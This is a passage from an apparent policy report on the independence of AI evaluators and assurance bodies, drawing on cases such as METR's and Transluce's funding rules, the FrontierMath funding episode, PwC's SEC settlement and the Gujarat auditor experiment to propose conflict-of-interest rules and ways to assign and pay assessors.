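The lack of a list of forbidden services matters little for METR, because its only disclosed advisory contract is with a public authority. It matters more for Apollo, which announced a product arm two months after publishing its norms. The norms bar grants from developers Apollo evaluates, but a large software order from one of them would be a sale, and none of the four rules mentions sales. Apollo could fix this by adding a rule on sales and updating the date on the norms.

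Transluce answers more of the questions. Its policy covers affiliates by defining "AI developers" to include organisations governed by substantially the same people as a developer, such as the OpenAI Foundation. It also covers spouses and dependants, requires disclosure of free computing, and gives the date of its last update, 3 November 2026. Transluce allows itself to sell evaluations and products to developers, but says it had carried out no paid evaluations by that date. This is candid, because readers could otherwise take the lack of paid evaluations so far as a promise not to do any.

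Even so, the policy would not always pass the test of the two strangers. It excludes people with a "significant" financial interest without defining "significant", and it defines "direct equity" but no rule uses the term. It also counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money. If someone left Anthropic on Monday and donated on Tuesday, their donation would not count towards the published share, however much Anthropic stock they still owned.

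### How a statement can mislead

The most common fault in independence statements is describing the body with adjectives instead of stating rules it must follow. If a body calls itself rigorous, impartial and committed to integrity, readers have no specific commitment they could catch it breaking. Drafters can test a statement by crossing out every sentence that the body could not break and seeing what is left.

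The tense of a verb can also mislead. METR writes that it "has not accepted" funding from AI companies, which describes only its past conduct and would not stop it from accepting some tomorrow. It also writes that it cannot accept donations from developers' employees, which is a rule. METR probably intends both statements as rules, and readers would probably take them that way, so it could write that it "will not accept" company funding without taking on a new commitment.

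Readers can also miss changes. A footnote on METR's About page records that earlier versions listed finding new security exploits among the things AI could not yet do. The page has no similar note about the change to the donation rule, although that change makes METR look better. A reader who had seen only the fundraising appeal would have an outdated idea of who can fund METR.

A statement about money can leave out other things of value, such as free computing, office space and friendships. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated someone at the audited company, would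 have to step aside.

Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. Social ties alone do not prove that, since METR can keep the people concerned off an assessment, but the ties still belong in the independence statement. A workable rule would name the relationships that exclude an assessor, such as living with someone who works for the developer, because people can check those more easily than they can agree on what counts as "strong social ties".

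Bak-Coleman objects more broadly that a charity between a donor and an evaluator does not remove the donor's influence. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded charities that then created the organisations checking those companies. His point about appearances is a good one, but excluding evaluators on this basis would go too far. Many of the people rich and interested enough to fund AI evaluation have invested in AI, and ruling out all such donors might leave evaluators more dependent on fees from developers. An evaluator can at least name any large donor it knows to hold a substantial stake in a company it assesses.

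Outsiders cannot check some promises that sound precise. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to its funding and its relationships with developers as well as to technical details. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename. There are good reasons for this before a model's release, but outsiders and most of the researchers' colleagues cannot tell whether the evaluator is following its conflict rules on a project they do not know exists. Whoever checks for conflicts therefore needs access to every project, and the evaluator should publish the client's name as soon as the reason for secrecy ends.

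A promise is much stronger if readers can see the body keep it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR used that right in the opening paragraph to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can't examine the missing evidence, but they can see that METR disclosed the redactions as it had said it would.

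### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of new problems for it, and the best models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper, the first to include an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

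OpenAI's funding attracted wide attention only in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the web forum LessWrong that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

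There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But people who read the o3 result as an independent test score did not know that OpenAI had paid for the questions and could see most of the answers. Even if the score was legitimate, they could not judge for themselves how much to trust it.

Epoch AI then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to tell future contributors more clearly at the outset about funding and access. In April 2025 it ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This gave outsiders a second figure, from someone other than the developer. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different set of problems, so the new result does not show that the earlier figure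 was false.

Epoch AI's *Funders* now gives the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more. One entry is a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Such a list is useful, but a list of donations alone would not show a commission like OpenAI's, which is a sale, so an independence statement has to cover contracts as well as gifts.

The case also shows why a general promise of transparency is not enough. Once Epoch AI had signed a contract with a secrecy clause, it could not tell contributors the truth without breaking the contract. A public promise to refuse such clauses, made before any client asked for one, would have helped.

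### A statement for the invented body

A good statement can be short. Bak-Coleman points out that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy on conflicts of interest is about a page long. The statement below uses the rules that earlier sections recommended for the invented body, numbered so that staff can cite them when they turn work down.

> Independence statement, version 1, 4 January 2027
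>
> In 2026 we earned 40% of our income from assessments, 30% from consultancy, 20% from monitoring software and 10% from training. Our largest client supplied 12%.
>
> 1. We will not assess an AI developer if, in the 12 months before we sign the assessment contract, we sold or gave it consultancy on AI, training designed for it, internal audits or monitoring software. If the developer still uses such work from an earlier date, an unconnected body must examine that work before we assess the developer.
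> 2. From the day we sign until 12 months after the assessment ends, we will not sell or offer those services to the developer, or discuss them with it.
> 3. These rules cover every company in our group or network and every company in the developer's group.
> 4. Our fees never depend on our findings. The only gifts we accept from developers are model access and computing credits for tests. We print the value of the credits on the report.
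> 5. In a year when we assess a developer, it may supply at most 10% of our income, or 25% if it buys only assessments. Above 10%, an outside expert reviews our conclusions.
> 6. Nobody may assess a developer if they or anyone they live with works for it or holds its shares, if they worked for it or advised it in the past 24 months, or if they are discussing a job there.
> 7. We sign no contract that stops us from naming a client or disclosing what it bought.
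> 8. The head of assessment applies these rules. Our outside directors settle disputes. The chief executive cannot grant exceptions.
> 9. The outside directors may let someone excluded by rule 6 explain technical records, but not score tests or draft findings. We disclose every such exception on the report.
> 10. Each month we update a public register of every developer that used our services in the past three years, with the services and dates. Anyone can report a suspected breach to the outside directors, who will publish their answer within 60 days.
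>
> We have not changed this statement since it was published. We will list each change here with its date and our reason.

The body could add a rule about competitors. Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations treat experts with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion. These experts may join the discussion but may not vote on the related recommendations. An assurance body could similarly let an assessor who owns shares in a rival developer explain a technical point but not help decide the conclusions.

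Before publishing, the body should give the draft to two people who did not write it and ask them to decide some awkward cases separately. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. Three cases would test this draft well:

- In March 2027 a sister company in Singapore runs a free workshop on AI policy for the staff of a developer's subsidiary. Rules 1 and 3 bar the body from signing an assessment contract with the developer until March 2028, provided that both readers agree the workshop was "designed for it".
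- An assessor's husband works for a developer but lives in another city. Rule 6 mentions only people who live with the assessor, so it would let her assess his employer. The body should add spouses and partners.
- The body finishes an assessment on 30 September 2027. On 1 May 2028 a salesperson invites the developer to a demonstration of monitoring software. This breaks rule 2 even if the developer buys nothing, because the bar lasts until 30 September 2028.

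In the third case, if the developer bought the software in May, a journalist could find the breach in a few minutes by comparing the date in the register with the date on the assessment report. The invitation alone would not appear in the register, and only the salesperson, their colleagues or the developer could report it. The body should therefore tell clients about rule 2 in the assessment contract and let its own staff write to the outside directors without going through their managers.

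## Enforcing the safeguards when the client chooses and pays

Readers can compare a public register of sales with the date on a report to catch an assurance body that sold software to a developer too soon after assessing it. Other breaches, such as tying a lead assessor's bonus to consultancy sales or a chief executive calling an assessor to ask for a softer finding, leave evidence only in the body's own files. Someone needs the right to inspect those files and the power to act on what they find.

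### Who can inspect an assessor

Outside AI, several kinds of inspector share that power:

| Inspector | Evidence it can normally see | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own contracts and invoices, and whatever the assessor chooses to show it | Refuse or end the appointment |
| Accreditor | Policies, risk analyses, assessment files and summary accounts | Suspend or withdraw accreditation |
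| Government regulator | Any record the law lets it demand, which may include emails, staff records and bonus plans | Fine, ban or sue |
| Oversight board for company auditors | Audit files, independence records and the firm's internal controls | Fine the firm, or bar it or its staff from the work |

Most evaluators of advanced AI models answer only to their clients and donors.

Under the EU's rules for platform audits, too, the client makes the first check on the auditor. The European Commission says the platform should review its past contracts with the auditor and assess the auditor's certificates, declarations and earlier audit reports. But the platform cannot see the auditor's bonus plan or which shares the auditor's staff own. The rules forbid the platform to use contract terms or incentives to influence the auditor's tests or conclusions. This protects the auditor during the audit,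 but the platform can still hire another firm the following year.

Accreditors can see more, but they can still miss forbidden sales. Under guidance approved by Italy's national accreditor, ACCREDIA (2019), assessors checking a certifier's impartiality can read its balance sheet and invoices, look up its shareholdings in the company register, and visit its offices to see whether a consultancy's staff work there. They may not audit the accounts in detail. According to the guidance, it is "almost impossible" to find out from the accounts certifiers provide what they earn from services other than certification, yet it lists a review of those accounts as the way to detect most forbidden sales. ACCREDIA can act on other evidence, such as a consultancy service advertised on a certifier's website, but a certifier trying to hide such a service would not advertise it.

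An accreditor of AI certifiers could ask each certifier for a yearly list of its clients and everything the certifier's group sold to each one. The accreditor's assessors should then pick the group's invoices at random and check that they appear on the list. Checking the list against the invoices instead would only confirm sales the certifier had already disclosed.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, has much stronger powers. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can also demand documents and testimony.

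### Australian auditors who did not report themselves

For *Building trust* (2025), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, tested how well auditors police their own independence. It combined internal data on about 2,900 auditors with public information about their clients and looked for warning signs such as high fees for other services or very long relationships. It then examined 48 auditors and their work for 53 clients.

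Fifteen of the 48 auditors (31%) had probably broken a specific rule: nine by auditing listed clients for longer than the rotation rules allow, five by having forbidden relationships with clients, and one by selling a forbidden service. ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, deliberately chose risky audits, so the 31% is not an estimate for the whole profession. The 14 who had probably broken the rules on rotation and relationships all worked alone or in small or medium-sized firms, and many AI assessors are also small.

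Some of the breaches were mistakes. Australian law normally limits an auditor to five successive years in a leading role with a listed client, but one auditor served a sixth because someone had typed the wrong start date into the firm's spreadsheet. Others were harder to excuse. An auditor had been the registered company secretary of at least two audit clients for more than 15 years, and told ASIC they had never felt their independence was in question.

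ASIC also found auditors who had checked the specific rules but given little thought to how their position would look to a reasonable outsider. Some copied the previous year's independence assessment without asking what had changed. Some named a second auditor as a safeguard without considering whether that person had the same conflict. In the most striking examples, auditors had not properly considered or documented a 36-year relationship, or fees for other services that were up to five times the audit fee.

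Before the review began, ASIC wrote to auditors asking them to report any breaches. None of the 15 did so until ASIC started making inquiries. Australian auditors must also give the client's directors a written declaration that, to the best of their knowledge, they have complied with the independence rules. An auditor who trusted the faulty spreadsheet could have signed that declaration in good faith. A platform or AI developer that accepts a similar declaration as proof may be relying on records that nobody has checked.

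By October 2025 ASIC had accepted three court-enforceable undertakings, issued one infringement notice and agreed to cancel one auditor's registration. One of the undertakings requires an independent expert to evaluate the firm's independence controls. ASIC was still investigating other cases.

Better-run firms had software that calculated when each auditor had to step down, and one told its auditors to plan for a successor two years ahead. An AI assurance body could use similar software for its bar periods. The software should not open an assessment file until someone has entered the date of the last sale and a second person has checked it.

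### How PwC relabelled forbidden work

One PwC partner got prohibited work past the firm's written rules, its internal reviewers and its clients' audit committees. The SEC (2019) found improper professional conduct on 19 PwC engagements for 15 listed clients between 2013 and 2016. PwC settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The most serious failures concerned a technology company that the SEC did not name. In 2014 the company wanted to install software for monitoring its financial controls. PwC was its auditor, so PwC could not design or install such a system. When the company's head of internal audit asked about independence, the PwC partner, Brandon Sprankle, replied that there would be "no issues", although he knew that PwC's policies ruled the work out. He then drafted a contract that described the job as assessment and recommendations. The company objected that it was outsourcing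 an implementation project. The final contract kept Sprankle's description, but PwC said in its presentation at the first project meeting that the goal was to "implement" the system.

A second project at the same company involved an upgrade of its business software. The audit committee had approved up to $290,000 for it as consulting. PwC's internal reviewers noticed that the client's internal auditors would contribute 1,000 hours, which made the project look like a forbidden joint internal audit. They told the team to remove those staff or ask PwC's independence office for a formal ruling. Sprankle did neither and instead changed the project's label from consulting to audit work. The reviewers approved it without asking why, and PwC did not tell the audit committee about the change.

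The PCAOB raised concerns about PwC's independence before the company filed its accounts for 2014. PwC and the company then approached the SEC's chief accountant, but PwC still described itself as independent in its audit report.

An inspector who read only the contracts would have found nothing wrong, because the proof was in emails, project plans and slides. A proper inspection of an AI assurance body has to start with what the client received. The inspector can find out from the developer's engineers who wrote the incident procedure, then compare their answer with the body's timesheets and invoices. A sudden change in how work is labelled should itself trigger a review.

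Under the settlement, PwC gave up $3.83 million in gains and paid $0.61 million in interest and a $3.5 million penalty (SEC, 2019). Sprankle paid $25,000 and could not practise before the SEC for at least four years. PwC's total of $7.94 million was about twice its gains, so on money alone, a firm would profit from such breaches if it expected to be caught less than 48% of the time. Bad publicity and the risk to a partner's career add to the deterrent.

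AI assurance bodies that no regulator inspects can write a penalty into their contracts. For example, a body that assessed a developer while barred from doing so could have to withdraw the report, notify everyone who had received it and pay an unconnected body to repeat the work. The body also needs someone to look for breaches. Its outside directors could appoint a reviewer for a fixed three-year term, with access to invoices, timesheets, staff records and bonus plans. The chief executive should not be able to end that appointment early.

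### New York City's rule for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require an independent audit of an AI system. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates.

Under the city's rules, auditors are not independent if they have ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The ban on self-review has no time limit, so it is stricter than the 12-month bar for platform auditors. The employment rule is weaker because it applies only during the audit. Someone who left the vendor a week before the audit could qualify if they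 had never worked on that tool.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). New York State's comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. In a sample of 32 companies, the department had found one possible breach and the state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

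Those figures concern employers' compliance and do not show how many auditors had conflicts of interest. But an agency that overlooks breaches by employers is unlikely to discover that an auditor owns shares in a vendor.

The law is also hard to enforce because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, each company decides for itself whether its tool does so. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) searched for every audit that employers had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, and had great difficulty locating and archiving them. If auditors had to file each report in a central register with a declaration of their interests, the city could see which firms were auditing which vendors and question the unusual cases.

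### Auditors who depend on software sellers

An assessor can also face pressure from a business that refers clients to it. Many technology companies need a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines their controls over matters such as security and privacy. They often buy software that collects the evidence, and the software vendor may refer them to an auditor.

Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year, of which $600,000 comes from 60 clients that one software seller referred. Each client pays $10,000, or 1% of the firm's income, so none would breach a limit on income from any one client. But if the seller started recommending another audit firm, the first could lose 60% of its income. An AI assurance body should therefore measure its dependence on each source of referrals as well as on each client.

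The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes a dispute that became public in spring 2026 over Delve, a compliance software start-up once valued at $300 million. In a series of anonymous articles, someone who claimed to be a former client alleged that Delve produced fake compliance reports and that its supposedly American auditors were shells for foreign "certification mills". Delve's founders deny this and call the articles a smear campaign. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, but the allegations remain unproven. If they are true, a rule on what the auditors sold to their clients would not have caught the problem, because it lay in the auditors' relationship with Delve.

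The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has since set out the risks of such arrangements. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about relying on one seller for referrals and about contracts that let the seller:

- set or change the audit fee, for example by selling the audit as part of a package;
- impose a deadline regardless of how much work the audit needs;
- sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client;
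- charge the auditor for access to evidence.

A seller's advertising can also compromise the auditor. The AICPA's code may prohibit promises such as a "100% pass rate", even if only the seller makes them. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* adds that accountants can be liable for false claims that others make on their behalf.

In May 2026 the AICPA also changed how accountants review each other's SOC 2 work. A single report can look good on its own, so where reviewers see warning signs, such as unrealistically short audits, they may now compare several reports, often about five, from different partners. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest the auditor did not tailor the work to each client. The firm may then have to revise its quality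 controls or let an outsider review finished audits. Experts re-examine some of the peer reviewers' conclusions, a sensible precaution because firms normally choose and pay their reviewers.

This method would work well for AI assessments. If a body published five reports on very different models with the same tests, the same sample sizes and nearly the same findings, an inspector would have reason to be suspicious even without seeing its accounts.

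### What the client can still do

Even if perfectly enforced, sales bans, waiting periods, walls and disclosures would let a developer choose, pay and replace its assessor, which is a serious objection to the whole approach.

Suppose the invented body now sells the developer only a yearly assessment for $500,000. If a severe report led the developer to go elsewhere for the next four years, the body would lose $2 million in fees. If it softened the report instead, it would break no rule as long as nobody could prove it had done so. Its disclosure would truthfully state that the fee was fixed and that it had no other business with the developer. S&P's analysts faced the same kind of threat from a client buying only a rating.

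The client's choice of assessor can bias assessments even if every assessor is honest and resists pressure. For example, three bodies might use different but defensible methods that would lead them to report two, five and eight serious failings in the same model. A developer that talks to all three before appointing one can usually guess which would report the fewest. If it appoints that body, readers see only the report with two failings.

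Funding an evaluator through donations solves only part of the problem, because a developer can still punish an evaluator that takes no fee by giving it less access next time.

Contract terms and public disclosure can limit some of the client's power without changing who pays. A developer could appoint its assessor for three years under a contract that includes a fixed list of the systems and records the developer must make available and prevents it from cancelling because of a finding. It could also agree to explain any change of assessor publicly. American listed companies must already announce within four business days that they have changed auditors and disclose certain disagreements, and the former auditor must say whether it accepts the company's account. These measures make it harder to punish an assessor, but the developer still chooses the assessor, who comes under pressure again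 as the three years run out.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a more radical change in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits, and the factories normally choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

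About half of the factories kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditors under both systems, so it was not simply due to more honest people joining the new one.

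The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. This matters for AI because assessments are meant to make systems safer as well as describe them correctly.

This is much stronger evidence than the studies of company auditors' fees, because the researchers assigned factories to the new system at random. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. An auditor who receives a fixed fee might simply do less work. The repeat checks made that risky, so anyone who copies the central fund should include repeat checks too.

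AI assessment differs from Gujarat's factory audits in other ways. A technician can measure the gas from a chimney again and get a comparable number, while two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI developer's incident plan is adequate. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, and a regulator with legal authority over the factories. An AI scheme could use repeat checks for reproducible work, such as testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack. For the rest, a second team could judge a sample without seeing the first team's conclusions.

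### Other ways to choose and pay assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers contribute to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the paper estimates its contribution at about $10 million to $50 million on 2025 figures. $10 million would buy at least 16 of the cheapest type of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, even at the top of the estimated price range.

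The fund's main advantage is that developers could set it up without waiting for a law. No single developer could reward a friendly assessor, and small assessors would have steadier income. But developers would still share an interest in mild assessments and could jointly threaten to stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but they also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene its founders. A better design would give outsiders a majority on the board, bind companies to contribute for at least five years and require every refusal of access to be published.

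An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to want risks assessed accurately. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of German boiler owners who, after a fatal explosion in 1865, founded an association that both inspected and insured their boilers. This was the origin of the first TÜV. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake when they judge risk.

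Insurers care most about losses they will have to cover. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident causes $10 billion of harm, the insurer bears 5% of it. An insurer may also accept a weak assessment to win a profitable client from a rival. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be too global and interconnected for ordinary insurance, and say the approach needs clear liability laws. The approach looks most promising for common, limited harms, such as an AI agent making wrong payments, because insurers can learn from many claims. It is least suited to rare catastrophes. Where the insurer also sells the certificate, as AIUC does, the earlier concerns about selling several services still apply.

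Assignment by a regulator is closest to what worked in Gujarat. A regulator could collect a fee from developers, exclude assessors with recent ties to the developer being assessed, and choose at random from the rest. Unlike a private fund, it could also use legal powers to secure access.

The assessors would then depend on the regulator for work. A government that has praised a developer, uses its models or wants it to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a damaging report. The regulator may also hesitate to expose failures that it should have noticed earlier. An independent public auditor, similar to New York's comptroller, could reduce this risk by checking the regulator's work. Random choice also requires enough qualified assessors. If only three bodies can test a model for biological risks and two are in a bar period, only one is available.

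Under a system of licensed verification organisations, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies to certify that developers meet them. LawAI traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and to Dean Ball's for "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that specialist verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their tests faster. The threat of losing a licence should also make them careful.

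LawAI mainly objects that, in most versions, developers would still choose and pay the verifier. Whether the risk of losing its licence outweighs that pressure depends on how often the government catches lenient verifiers. Suppose a verifier has eight clients that each pay $500,000 a year, and one will certainly leave if it receives a bad report. The verifier would earn $3.5 million a year if it reported honestly and $4 million if it were lenient, unless the government found out and revoked its licence. Counting only one year's income, leniency is more profitable if the chance of being caught and losing the licence is below 12.5%. New York City's department found about one possible breach for every 17 that the state's auditors found, or roughly 6%. A regulator that checked verifiers no better than that would give them a financial reason to be lenient.

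For the most advanced developers, the evidence is strongest for having a regulator assign the assessor, with a compulsory fee and repeat checks. Where no law provides for this, a pooled fund is the best substitute. Licensing could be combined with random assignment, which would keep the specialist knowledge and stop developers from choosing their assessors.

Legislators have mostly favoured licensing, and have left the choice of verifier to developers. LawAI described the position in summer 2026 as follows:

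| Place | Measure | Status in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July, not law |
| California | SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body | Failed |
| Connecticut | A pilot scheme of several years lets the state approve up to five verifiers | Enacted in spring |
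| Virginia | A state commission is to study the model | Study ordered, no scheme enacted |

Under Connecticut's law, a certificate helps a company defend itself in court but does not fully protect it from liability, which gives judges a chance to examine how the verifier reached its conclusion. Connecticut could learn much more from the pilot by letting half of the participating companies choose their verifier, assigning one at random to the other half, and having a separate team repeat a sample of the tests in both groups.
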